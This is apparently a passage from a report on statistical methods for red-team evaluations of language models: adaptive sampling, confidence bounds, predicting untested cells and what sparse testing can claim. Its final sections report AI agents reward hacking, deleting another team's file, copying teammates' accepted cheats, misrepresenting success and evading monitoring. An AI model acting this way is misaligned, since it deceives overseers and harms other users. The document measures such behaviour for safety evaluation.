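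Other adaptive decisions bias the rate upwards. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, show that stopping after good results does this, as does choosing which cell to report because its rate is high. If an evaluator runs a cell until its first success, the measured rate is 1 divided by the number of runs, and its average is

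$$\frac{p\,\log(1/p)}{1-p}$$

where *p* is the true ASR. For a true ASR of 10%, this gives 25.6%. Choosing the top cell has a similar effect. If all 480 cells had an ASR of 10%, the highest rate in 50 runs per cell would be about 25% on average. A search that samples adaptively, stops on success and reports its best cell can therefore err in either direction.

The bias does not always matter. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the overestimation of winning options in experiments, suggests that uncorrected estimates should perform well when the only aim is to choose the best option. A developer deciding which weakness to investigate first can therefore use the raw rates, but anyone publishing an ASR needs to correct it first.

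### Weights, random runs and confirmation

Inverse-probability weighting can still recover the grid average if the evaluator records the probability of choosing each cell before every run. Thompson sampling doesn't produce these probabilities directly, but software can estimate them by repeating the random draws thousands of times without running any attacks.

Weighting doesn't work with UCB methods, which usually give one cell a probability of 1 and all others 0, or with elimination, which gives dropped cells a probability of 0. The simplest remedy is to reserve part of the budget for random runs and estimate the grid average from those alone. With a 10% reserve on the constructed grid, the 95% margin of error on the grid average is at most 2 points, not counting uncertainty from the choice of requests. The random runs can also reveal weaknesses in cells that the adaptive search abandoned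 too early.

To estimate a cell's own ASR, the evaluator needs a fixed number of fresh runs, as with the flagged cells earlier. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, similarly compared attacks on a defence by using one set of responses to choose the strongest of nine attacks, a second to set the defence, and a third to measure how well the chosen attack worked. After an adaptive search for new attacks, they tested the final prompts on newly generated responses because selection had biased the search scores.

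### Stopping early without false confidence

An evaluator who checks results as they arrive may want to stop once the answer looks clear. An ordinary 95% interval allows for only one look, at a sample size fixed in advance. With ten evenly spaced looks, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value rises from 5% to about 19%, and stopping at a striking result makes it more likely that the reported interval is one that misses. This problem, called optional stopping, affects Tava's study, where the decision to end training came after all three runs had met the target for reduced diversity at a checkpoint. Tava therefore describes its intervals as nominal.

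A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The evaluator can look after every run and stop at any point. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how models work, gives a simple version. After *n* runs, the interval is the measured rate plus or minus

$$b_n=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}},\qquad \delta_n=\frac{6\delta}{\pi^2n^2}$$

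With δ = 0.05, the values of δ_n for all possible sample sizes add up to 5%, so the total chance of error stays within that limit. The intervals are much wider than ordinary ones:

| Runs | Ordinary 95% margin, ASR of 20% | Confidence sequence margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8 points | 25.9 points |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points | 9.5 points |
| 4,800 | 1.1 points | 4.7 points |

The same formula works for a single cell in a bandit test, with *n* as the number of runs in that cell, provided each run uses a new random request. The interval is valid at every sample size, so it holds even though earlier results determined how many runs the cell got. To allow for choosing the most striking of 480 cells afterwards, the evaluator divides δ by 480, which widens the margin at 100 runs from 26 to 31 points.

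*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) builds confidence sequences for the average over a whole test when the questions are chosen adaptively. One of its methods works like a bet against each possible value of the average. If a value is correct, the bet does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting stake is at most 5%. The method rules out any value whose bet reaches that level.

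The bets require selection probabilities that are known and above zero. When some of these probabilities are very small, the bets must be small too, and the intervals shrink slowly. Hsu and Shekhar therefore tried mixing in some uniform sampling. On some data sets, uniform sampling alone did better than their adaptive rules.

### The same 24,000 runs, even or adaptive

An earlier example had 40 weak cells with an ASR of 30% and 440 others with 10%. An adaptive plan with one decision point could start with 20 runs in each of the 480 cells, using 9,600 runs. The evaluator then keeps the 180 cells with the most successes and gives each 80 fresh runs, using the remaining 14,400. Each of these 180 cells has then been tested once with each of the 100 requests. To avoid selection bias, the evaluator uses only the 80 fresh runs to test whether a cell's ASR is above 10%.

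| Aim | Measure | Even spread | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the grid average | 95% margin of error | 0.4 points | 0.6 points |
| Compare two models | Smallest detectable difference | 1.7 points | 2.7 points |
| Find weak cells, Benjamini–Hochberg | Found, of 40 | 34 | 38 |
| | False alarms | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Find weak cells, Bonferroni | Found, of 40 | 22 | 33 |
| | False alarms | 0.03 | 0.01 |

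These figures are based on the assumption that the runs are independent. The adaptive plan finds more weak cells with fewer false alarms because it stops testing most of the safe cells early and has fewer comparisons to correct for. Its advantage is greatest under the stricter Bonferroni rule.

The even spread gives a better estimate of the grid average, because the adaptive plan can use only its first stage for that estimate. Pooling both stages would give an ASR of about 13.2%, compared with the true average of 11.7%.

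An even spread is also better for comparing two models, since both then face the same attacks in the same languages. The adaptive plan's second stage may test them in quite different cells. But the first stage may be nearly as good as the even spread if the evaluator spreads all 100 requests across its cells. With a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same request, the smallest detectable difference is 6.9 points for the first stage, compared with 6.7 for the even spread.

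Other adaptive methods are designed for measurement. A chapter by Stanford AIMS Lab describes choosing each attack to match the current estimate of a model's robustness, since an attack that nearly always fails or succeeds reveals little. According to the chapter, this reduces the number of test items by half to two-thirds, but the evaluator first needs results from many other models to establish how difficult each attack is. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) identifies the best of several models by using a bandit to choose which model to test on which question, while keeping the confidence intervals valid.

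The two-stage plan's advantage in finding weak cells depends on how clearly they differ from ordinary cells in the first stage. If ordinary cells had an ASR of 1% and weak ones 5%, a weak cell's first 20 runs would often contain no successes, and the evaluator would drop nearly 12 of the 40 weak cells. With the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, the two-stage plan would find about 11 of the 40, and the even spread would find about 4.

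## Predicting the cells that were not run

The designs described so far leave many cells with few runs or none. Of the 480 cells, the half-size fraction skips 240, and the two-stage search gives 300 only 20 runs each. Statistical models can estimate the ASR in these cells from related ones, for example by using an attack's results in seven languages to predict its ASR in the eighth. The estimates take almost no compute, but they are reliable only if these cells follow the same pattern as the rest.

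### Combining a cell's runs with a prediction

A simple model gives each attack, language and target model its own effect on the log-odds scale:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\mu+a_{\text{attack}}+l_{\text{language}}+m_{\text{model}}+\varepsilon_{\text{cell}}$$

Here μ is the log-odds in a typical cell, and ε is the part specific to one cell, including interactions. A mixed (or hierarchical) model treats the values of a term as draws from a bell curve and estimates the width of that curve from the data.

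Suppose a typical cell has an ASR of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If encoding doubles the odds, and Thai and model Y each multiply them by 1.5, all three together multiply them by 4.5. The predicted odds for encoding in Thai on model Y are 1 to 2, or an ASR of 33%. With enough runs in other cells to estimate the three effects, we can make this prediction without running that cell.

If the cell does have some runs, the model combines them with the prediction. On the log-odds scale, the estimate is approximately

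$$w\cdot\text{measured}+(1-w)\cdot\text{predicted},\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

where τ is the standard deviation of ε across cells and *s* is the standard error of the cell's own measurement. With few runs, *s* is large and the estimate stays close to the prediction. Statisticians call this pull towards the prediction shrinkage.

Suppose τ is 0.5 and the attack succeeds in 6 of 10 runs. The measured log-odds are 0.41 and *s*² is 0.42, so *w* is 0.25/0.67, or about 0.375. The estimate is 0.375 × 0.41 + 0.625 × (−0.69) = −0.28, which converts to an ASR of 43%. With more runs at the same measured rate, the estimate moves towards 60%:

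| Runs in the cell | Measured ASR | Weight on the measurement | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 33% | 16% to 57% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.38 | 43% | 26% to 62% |
| 50 | 60% | 0.75 | 53% | 41% to 65% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 0.98 | 60% | 57% to 63% |

The ten runs alone would give a Wilson interval of 31% to 83%, so using the related cells narrows it considerably. But the interval for the untested cell is still 41 points wide, even though the calculation treats the three main effects as known exactly. Leaving ε out of the model would hide that uncertainty, and the crossed studies described earlier found interactions too large to ignore.

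### Mixed models in AI evaluation

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models. They recommend it for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where they consider conventional t-tests unreliable. One of their examples compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 questions each. With so much data, the shrunken estimates were close to the plain averages, so this example provides little evidence about how well the framework works on small samples.

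Another example uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, and repeats each task only ten times because the higher reasoning settings use so many tokens. On most tasks, the models either succeeded every time or failed every time. Luettgau and colleagues therefore gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution. If harmful requests show the same pattern, ignoring the correlation between repeats would make *s* too small and shrink the result too little.

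When there are few runs, the estimate also depends on the prior, which is the range of values for τ that the evaluator considers plausible before seeing the data. In a comparison of coding with reasoning, Luettgau and colleagues used a prior with a scale of 0.1 for the spread between the two domains. The domains differed by about 1.8 on the log-odds scale (47% correct against 84%). The study had thousands of answers, which were enough to outweigh the prior, but ten runs would be too few. If τ were fixed at 0.1, the estimate for the cell with 6 successes in 10 would be 34% instead of 43%. Evaluators should try several priors and report how much the estimates change.

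They also treat two models as equivalent if one model's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is risky with small samples, because a very wide interval can easily contain a narrower one. It should not be the basis for a claim that two models are equally safe.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) fits mixed models to results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. It calls accuracy "benchmark accuracy" when the evaluator treats the questions as fixed and "generalized accuracy" when the evaluator treats them as a sample.

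The correct interval depends on whether the evaluator is estimating benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the usual standard error gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Those intervals are valid for generalized accuracy, but repeated trials narrow them and a mixed model narrows them further. The added precision comes from further assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check.

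A mixed model also estimates each question's difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, these estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned. A red-team evaluator could use similar estimates to find requests that nearly every model answers, then check whether those requests are harmful at all.

The model can also help decide how to divide later runs. On two sets of reasoning problems, the language models NIST describes averaged about 83%. Results varied more between questions on one set and more between repeats of the same question on the other, so extra repeats would be more useful on the latter.

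### Tables with few hidden dimensions

Matrix completion fills the gaps in a table by assuming that a few hidden numbers for each row and column generate all the entries. The rank is how many hidden numbers each row and column needs. In a rank-1 table, every entry is one row number multiplied by one column number. Here is an invented example with two missing cells:

| | English | Spanish | Thai |
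|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Encoding | 10% | 20% | ? |
| Conversation | 15% | ? | 60% |

In English, encoding succeeds twice as often as role-play, and conversation succeeds three times as often. The other known entries have the same ratios. If the ratios hold everywhere, encoding in Thai has an ASR of 2 × 20% = 40%, and conversation in Spanish has 3 × 10% = 30%.

A rank-2 table adds a second product to the first, so it can represent attacks that are unusually strong in one group of languages and weak in another. If the evaluator arranges the constructed grid as 12 attacks by 40 combinations of model and language, a rank-1 table has 51 numbers to estimate and a rank-2 table has 100. The evaluator would have to run at least 51 cells for rank 1 and at least 100 for rank 2, including at least two in every row and column for rank 2.

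Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, applied the idea to published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores were available, or 23%. After converting percentages to log-odds and putting the benchmarks on a common scale, they predicted each score as

$$\hat x_{mb}=\mu+a_m+b_b+u_{m1}v_{b1}+u_{m2}v_{b2}$$

The first three terms are an overall average, an offset for the model and an offset for the benchmark. The two products are the rank-2 part and represent interactions. Software finds the hidden numbers by solving for the benchmarks' numbers with the models' numbers fixed, then doing the reverse, and repeating until the results settle.

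Rank 2 gave the lowest error on scores that the researchers had hidden. Two dimensions also explained over 90% of the variance in completely filled parts of the table. This second result is less impressive than it sounds, because those parts had at most four or five dimensions in total. One had 42 models but only 4 benchmarks, and another had 13 benchmarks but only 6 models.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points for guessing each benchmark's average. They then found a set of five benchmarks that predicted the rest with a median error of 3.9 points, or 4.55 points when they considered only low-cost benchmarks. The models had 31 published scores on average, so running five benchmarks would avoid most of the work.

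However, the 3.9-point figure is optimistic, because the researchers chose the five benchmarks using the same data they used to measure the error, and counted the scores on those five as predictions with zero error.

### Using predictions to sharpen an average

An evaluator who wants only an average can use predictions more safely. Suppose a new model has been tested on 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, chosen at random, with an ASR of 15%. Predictions based on other models average 12% for those 100 requests and 14% for all 1,000. The 100 tested requests therefore seem slightly harder for an attacker than the full set, and the evaluator can adjust for this:

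$$15\%+(14\%-12\%)=17\%$$

If the predictions are all 5 points too high, the error cancels out, because it raises the 12% and the 14% equally.

*CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) combines this correction with matrix completion, using a table with one row per model and one column per prompt. The method can't test its predictions on results it used to make them, so it divides the tested prompts into ten groups. It hides the new models' results on one group, predicts them from all the other results, and repeats this for each group.

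Tests of the method covered five data sets, on instruction-following, multiple-choice questions, answers with supporting evidence, translation and software repair. With only a small share of prompts tested, the confidence intervals for a model's average score were on average over 20% narrower than ordinary ones, and over 30% narrower on one data set. Testing about 45% of the prompts gave the same precision as testing 60% without predictions, which is one-quarter fewer prompts. The intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time, as intended.

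Filling in the table and averaging it without correction failed this test and, on some data sets, produced larger errors than ignoring the untested prompts. Fisch and colleagues avoid much of this risk by giving less weight to predictions that correlate poorly with the real results. With enough data, their estimate is at least as precise as the ordinary average.

Their variance formula shows how much an evaluator can expect to gain. If *f* is the share of prompts tested and *r* is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, the width of the interval relative to an ordinary one is

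$$\sqrt{1-(1-f)\,r^2}$$

With 10% of the prompts tested, a correlation of 0.75 makes the interval 30% narrower, and one of 0.3 makes it only 4% narrower. Randomness in the responses limits the correlation. If the intraclass correlation between repeats of a request is 0.5, *r* can't exceed √0.5, or about 0.71, even with perfect knowledge of every request's success probability, so the interval can be at most 26% narrower.

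To use this method for red-teaming, the evaluator needs results from other models on the same attacks and requests, scored by a similar judge. The tested requests must also be a random sample. An evaluator who ran an adaptive search would have to weight the results or use only the reserve of random runs. The statistical guarantee covers averages and differences between models. It holds no matter how poor the individual predictions are, so it provides no assurance about any one cell.

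### Gaps that are not random

Results are often missing for a reason. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that their table over-represents popular models on popular benchmarks, and developers may also withhold poor scores. The researchers measured their prediction errors by hiding published scores, so the errors for unpublished scores could be larger.

An adaptive red-team search creates a similar problem, because most of its data on an attack come from languages and models where the attack works unusually well. A predictor fitted to those data will tend to overestimate the ASR for other languages and models.

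Safety results may also be harder to predict than results on general ability. Of the 132 benchmarks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos could compare with at least one other, 127 had a correlation of at least 0.85, positive or negative, with their closest match. A suite of safety tests had the weakest correlation, at 0.62. However, this is only one suite, and some of the high correlations are based on as few as five models.

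### New attacks and languages

A new attack has no results yet, so a mixed model can only treat it as a random draw from the population of attacks. Suppose a typical cell has an ASR of 10% and the attacks' effects have a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale. The 95% interval for a new attack then runs from 1.5% to 44%. Matrix completion does no better, because it can't estimate a row's latent factors when the row is empty.

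Running a few tests on a new model makes predictions of its other scores much more accurate. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores for 27 models, using data from other models only if they were released earlier. The median error fell from 9.2 points with one of the new model's scores revealed to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. They again counted revealed scores as having zero error, which exaggerates the improvement. Grok 3 Beta, for example, had only 21 scores, so revealing ten set almost half of its errors to zero.

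### Isolated failures disappear

Suppose an evaluator tests one model with 12 attacks in 8 languages. The ASR is 5% in 95 of the 96 cells and 85% in the remaining one, encoding in Thai, which the evaluator has not run. A mixed model or a rank-1 table fitted to the other cells would predict 5% for it. The evaluator would then miss the model's only serious weakness, even though the median prediction error across all 96 cells would be zero and the mean error would be 0.8 points.

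Shrinkage can hide such a failure even after the evaluator has found it. Suppose the attack succeeds in 8 of 10 runs in that cell. If the prediction is 5% and τ is 0.5, the combined estimate is only about 20%. Yet if the true ASR were 5%, eight or more successes in ten independent runs would happen in about one of every 600 million sets of ten runs. Evaluators should therefore look at the raw counts as well as the shrunken estimates. Replacing the bell curve for ε with a heavier-tailed distribution also helps, because it allows for a few cells that differ greatly from the rest.

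Testers can check some patterns before relying on them. Arif and colleagues, who predicted how classifiers perform when several changes affect the input, first assumed that the changes act independently. If a classifier is right on 90% of images after one change and 80% after another, it should then be right on 72% after both. With three changes at five strengths each, they would run the 90 tests that involve one or two changes, then use a chi-squared test to compare the accuracy for each pair with the product of its two single-change accuracies. If the products fit, they can predict the 125 tests that involve all three changes by multiplying in the same way. If not, they train a separate model that allows for interactions.

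The approach used 60% to 80% fewer model calls, but a good fit for pairs of changes does not rule out a failure that occurs only when all three changes are combined. In a red-team grid, this would be a weakness that appears only with a particular combination of attack, language and model.

### Checking predictions on held-out cells

The evaluator checks a model's predictions against results from held-out cells, which were not used to fit the model. These should be a random sample of the cells that the evaluator planned to skip. Holding out some of the cells already run saves compute, but it tests the predictions only on cells like those the evaluator chose to run.

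The half-size fraction described earlier set aside 50 runs for each of 12 such cells. Before running them, the evaluator should save each prediction and its interval. The intervals need to allow for noise in the new measurements as well as uncertainty in the prediction. If they are 90% intervals, about 11 of the 12 results should fall inside. With correct intervals, four or more results would fall outside only about 3% of the time, so seeing that many misses would be good evidence that the intervals are too narrow.

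Measurement noise also makes predictions look worse than they are. At an ASR of 20%, a measurement from 50 runs has a standard error of 5.7 points. If the root-mean-square difference between the predictions and the measurements is 11 points, the root-mean-square error against the true ASRs is √(11² − 5.7²), or about 9.4 points.

A median error is useful for judging typical cells but is little help in detecting rare, large errors. In the benchmark study, the median error was 4.6 points, but the 90% intervals were about 27 points wide. A red-team evaluator should therefore report the held-out cells where the real ASR was furthest above the forecast. This check can still miss a problem, because if just one of the 240 skipped cells is unusually weak, a random sample of 12 has a 95% chance of leaving it out.

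### When to use predictions

Predictions are well suited to deciding which cells to run next. As with the surrogates used in active testing, a bad prediction wastes some runs but need not bias the final result. The evaluator can start with cells that have a high predicted ASR or a wide interval, and keep some random runs to look for weaknesses the model fails to predict. Predictions can also make an average more precise if the evaluator corrects them with a random sample of real results.

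A safety claim should clearly distinguish predictions from measurements. Suppose the ASR was below 5% in all 240 cells that the evaluator ran, and the model predicts less than 5% in the other 240. Reporting an ASR below 5% "in all 480 cells" would imply that the evaluator had tested the whole grid. The evaluator should report the 240 measured results and, separately, the predictions with their intervals and the results of the held-out check. In a published table, listing the number of runs and successes beside every estimate lets readers see which cells have no runs.

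## What sparse coverage lets an evaluator claim

Suppose an evaluator runs 96 of the 480 cells and 4% of the attempts succeed. The evaluator could report the 4% as a result for those 96 cells, use it to estimate the rate for the whole grid, or cite it as a reason to call the models safe. Chouldechova and colleagues would call these descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims. All three use the same figure, but the inferential claim needs more evidence than the descriptive one, and the evaluative claim needs more still.

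### Five claims in order of strength

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Designs that can provide it |
|---|---|---|
| A failure exists | One success that a person has checked | Any design, including an adaptive search |
| The tested cells have a certain ASR | A planned number of runs per cell, on different requests | Even spread, fractional design, covering array, fresh runs after a search |
| The grid has a certain average ASR | Runs in every cell, or in a random sample with known probabilities | Even spread, active testing, the random reserve of an adaptive search |
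| No cell has an ASR above a certain limit | Enough runs in every cell | Even spread, if the budget is large enough |
| The model is safe outside the grid | An argument about attacks and conditions that the test left out | No design on its own |

A fractional design can also support a claim about the grid average, but only if the interactions it ignores are small.

An evaluator can claim that a failure exists regardless of how they found it. In March 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, reported on a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. At least one attack succeeded against every model, which is firm evidence that each can fail, even though the participants chose their attacks freely instead of sampling them from a defined population.

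No test with random outcomes can show that a model has no failures. An evaluator who sees no successful attacks can only put an upper limit on how often attacks succeed.

### What zero successes can show

If *n* independent runs in a cell all fail, setting the chance of that result, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the cell's ASR:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If 50 runs of a cell produce no successful attacks, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its ASR is 5.8%. A cell with a higher ASR would produce no successful attacks in 50 runs less than 5% of the time. A quick approximation, 3/*n*, gives 6%. The Wilson interval given earlier for the same result ended at 7.1% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

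The 5.8% limit applies to single attempts, so it does not cover an attacker who retries. It also assumes 50 different requests and a judge that never misses a success. If the judge catches only 80% of successes, the limit on the true attack success rate is 5.8%/0.8, or 7.3%.

The limit is too low if the evaluator applies it separately to every clean cell in a large grid. If all 480 cells had an ASR of 6%, about 22 of them would still show no successes in 50 runs. The evaluator would report a limit of 5.8% for each of the 22 and be wrong every time. With the Bonferroni correction, the limit becomes

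$$1-\left(\frac{0.05}{480}\right)^{1/50}\approx 16.8\%$$

With 95% confidence, every clean cell then has an ASR below about 17%.

However, if no attack succeeds in any of the 480 cells, the 5.8% limit holds for all of them at once. Any cell with a success rate above 5.8% would have had at least a 95% chance of producing a success, however safe the other cells were. The wider limit applies in the more common case where attacks succeed in some cells and the evaluator wants to make a claim about the rest.

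The next table shows how many runs each limit takes. The totals are for the whole grid.

| Upper limit on the ASR | Runs per cell if every cell is clean | Total | Runs per cell if only some are clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 6,720 | 42 | 20,160 |
| 10% | 29 | 13,920 | 88 | 42,240 |
| 5% | 59 | 28,320 | 179 | 85,920 |
| 1% | 299 | 143,520 | 913 | 438,240 |

The budget of 24,000 runs can support a limit of 20% on the clean cells of a mixed grid, but not a limit of 10%. A limit of 1% would take nearly as many runs as the full grid of 480,000, and the evaluator would have to find 913 different requests instead of 100.

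### When most cells never ran

Even if the evaluator knows that the average ASR of the 96 cells is exactly 4%, the average for the full grid could be anywhere from 0.8% to 80.8% without further assumptions. The other 384 cells make up 80% of the grid. If every attack in them fails, the grid average is 0.2 × 4% = 0.8%. If every attack succeeds, it is 0.8% + 80% = 80.8%.

More runs in the same 96 cells would not narrow this range, because its width is the share of cells the evaluator did not run. They would have to run 456 cells to narrow it to 5 points.

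An evaluator can narrow the range by making an assumption about the untested cells, as long as the report states it. If no untested cell has an ASR above 30%, the grid average is at most 0.8% + 0.8 × 30% = 24.8%. Predictions fitted to the tested cells give a much narrower range but rest on a stronger assumption. Readers who doubt an assumption can substitute their own number.

Random selection narrows the range without any assumption about particular cells. Suppose the evaluator drew the 96 cells at random and their ASRs have a standard deviation of 8 points. The standard error of the average is

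$$\frac{8}{\sqrt{96}}\times\sqrt{1-\frac{96}{480}}\approx 0.73\text{ points}$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 2.6% to 5.4%, before allowing for the choice of requests. The square root on the right reduces the error because a fifth of the grid is no longer unknown. This interval can be too narrow if a handful of cells account for nearly all the successes, since the sample may have missed them.

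The covering array described earlier also has 96 cells, but a fixed rule picks them. The evaluator can make the choice random by adding the same random whole number from 0 to 4 to every sum of attack and language before taking the remainder. Each cell then has a one-in-five chance of selection, so the average is unbiased, and the array still covers every pair. However, the evaluator can't use the standard error above, because the 96 cells are not chosen independently.

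### How many weak cells could remain

Suppose all 96 randomly chosen cells come out clean, and suppose the testing is thorough enough that it never misses a weak cell. If the grid contains *D* weak cells, the chance that the sample avoided them all is

$$\binom{480-D}{96}\bigg/\binom{480}{96}\approx 0.8^D$$

This is 5.3% for 13 weak cells and 4.2% for 14. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that no more than 13 cells are weak. The limit falls slowly as the sample grows:

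| Random cells run, all clean | Weak cells that may remain |
|---|---|
| 48 | 27 |
| 96 | 13 |
| 240 | 4 |
| 384 | 1 |

If only one cell in the grid is weak, the evaluator has to run 456 cells, or 95% of the grid, to have a 95% chance of including it. A sample is therefore a poor way to show that there are no weak cells, though it can show that there are few.

The limit on how many weak cells could remain rises further if testing can miss weaknesses. If weak cells have an attack success rate (ASR) of 10% and each chosen cell gets only ten runs, all ten attacks on a weak cell fail 35% of the time, and the cell passes. About 21 weak cells could then remain, including some of the 96 that tested clean.

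These limits hold only if the evaluator chose the 96 tested cells at random. If the evaluator chose them for convenience, all 384 untested cells could be weak. If the tested cells form a covering array and none of them is weak, the evaluator can still claim that no attack–language pair is weak on all five models, because every pair ran on one of them.

### Average risk and the worst cell

Suppose 479 cells have an ASR of 1% and one has 80%. The grid average is about 1.2%, which is the success rate to expect from an attacker who picks cells at random. A determined attacker would look for the weak cell. Only 96 cells involve the affected model, so an attacker who tried each attack once in each language would reach the weak cell within 96 attempts. They could then use it for other requests and tell other people about it, so the relevant ASR would be 80% rather than the grid average.

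Public competitions show how unevenly attackers succeed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a website that publishes the company's safety results, lists 157,308 successful attacks in 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, or 2.8% per attempt. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded, averaging about 133 successes each. A developer who planned for an attacker with a 2.8% chance per attempt would therefore be averaging people who never got through with people who got through repeatedly. An earlier challenge that the company ran with the UK AI Security Institute had a similar success rate of 3.4%, with 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models (Gray Swan, 2025).

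Averages can also hide how much harm each failure does. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response by Princeton researchers to draft guidance from NIST, contrasts an AI agent that returns results in the wrong format with one that deletes a production database, even though each counts as one failure. The comment recommends reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity alongside the average. It says the NIST draft already notes that high-stakes assessments may focus on worst-case behaviour.

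An average is still the right measure for some purposes, such as estimating how many harmful responses a model gives to people who make one casual attempt. But it can't support a claim about someone who is searching for an attack that works.

### Attacks that come after the test

Even if the 12 attacks were a random sample of all attacks, a new attack drawn the same way would have a 1 in 13 chance of being stronger than all of them. With ten new attacks, the chance that at least one is stronger than all 12 is 10/22, or 45%.

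Real attackers probably do better than that. They can learn which defences the released model has and keep only the attacks that get past them. All 12 attacks in the test existed before the release, so their success rates are weak evidence about attacks designed in response to it.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) describes a broader version of this problem in estimating catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Analysts have neither observed nor anticipated many of the risks, so they can't assign them probabilities. The paper warns against inferring future risks only from past experience, and proposes systematically writing and refining scenarios of possible catastrophes to fill some of the gaps. An evaluator can do something similar by asking people to invent attacks for the model under test. This may find new failures, but the invented attacks are not a random sample either.

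The conditions of use can also change after the test, even if the attacks don't. Gringras found that a model scoring 90% on a social bias benchmark could score 99% on the same questions without the multiple-choice options. The two formats also used different scoring methods, so the higher score doesn't show that the model became less biased. The 90% applies only to the question format and scoring method that produced it.

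### Reading the December 2026 tracker

Gray Swan launched its tracker at the start of December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a flaw in a task or its scoring instead of doing the task properly. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios from 11 environments. Each variant of a scenario ran five times. The tracker lists scores for 20 models, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

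The benchmark does not involve jailbreaks, but its scenarios play the same role as cells, so the five claims apply to it as well.

The results clearly support the claim that failures exist. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's score is above zero, so it cheated at least once.

They also support claims about average rates on these 25 scenarios. A gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be sampling error. Smaller gaps are less certain. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, while Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. If Neon's interval is about as wide, the difference between the two would not be significant in an unpaired test. Because both models were tested on the same scenarios, a paired test might show whether they differ.

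Readers can infer little about the worst scenario from the averages. A mean of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could come from a rate of 0.8% in each, or 20% in one and zero in the other 24. A mean of 4.1% could come from a model that cheats every time in one scenario and almost never in the others. According to Faisal, Gray Swan publishes the results for each model and environment, so readers can check how concentrated the cheating is.

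Five runs per variant are also too few to show that a particular variant is safe. If a model never cheats in five runs, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its cheating rate is still 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. The benchmark is therefore much better for comparing models' average behaviour than for showing that a model is safe on any one task.

Going beyond the 25 scenarios takes other evidence. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, puts such a step in the headline, from cheating on low-stakes tasks to trouble where the stakes are higher. There is some support for it. Faisal mentions research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But this does not mean that a model with a low score will behave well elsewhere, and two other studies give reasons for doubt:

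- *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models with near-zero rates on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions.
- Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

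An evaluator who tested only single agents on standard tasks would have had no data on either condition.

Rates of cheating also vary with the tasks and the way of counting. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, notes that NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. His own audit of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks found it in 37.1% of successful runs under the basic prompt. Part of the gap arises because his figure counts only successful runs. The models passed 41.5% of all attempts and passed 26.1% honestly, so they passed about 15% by cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AISI, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. These results don't contradict the tracker's 0.8%, because they come from different tasks.

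To make a claim about ordinary use, an evaluator needs a sample of ordinary sessions. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of the agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of it evading monitoring. The sessions came from two collections, one public and one from the research group's own work, so other users' agents may behave differently.

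### Why limited claims are still useful

Even if a sparse test can't show that a model is safe, it can be worth running. Developers have to decide whether to release the model anyway, and a limited claim can be enough for a decision with a clear threshold.

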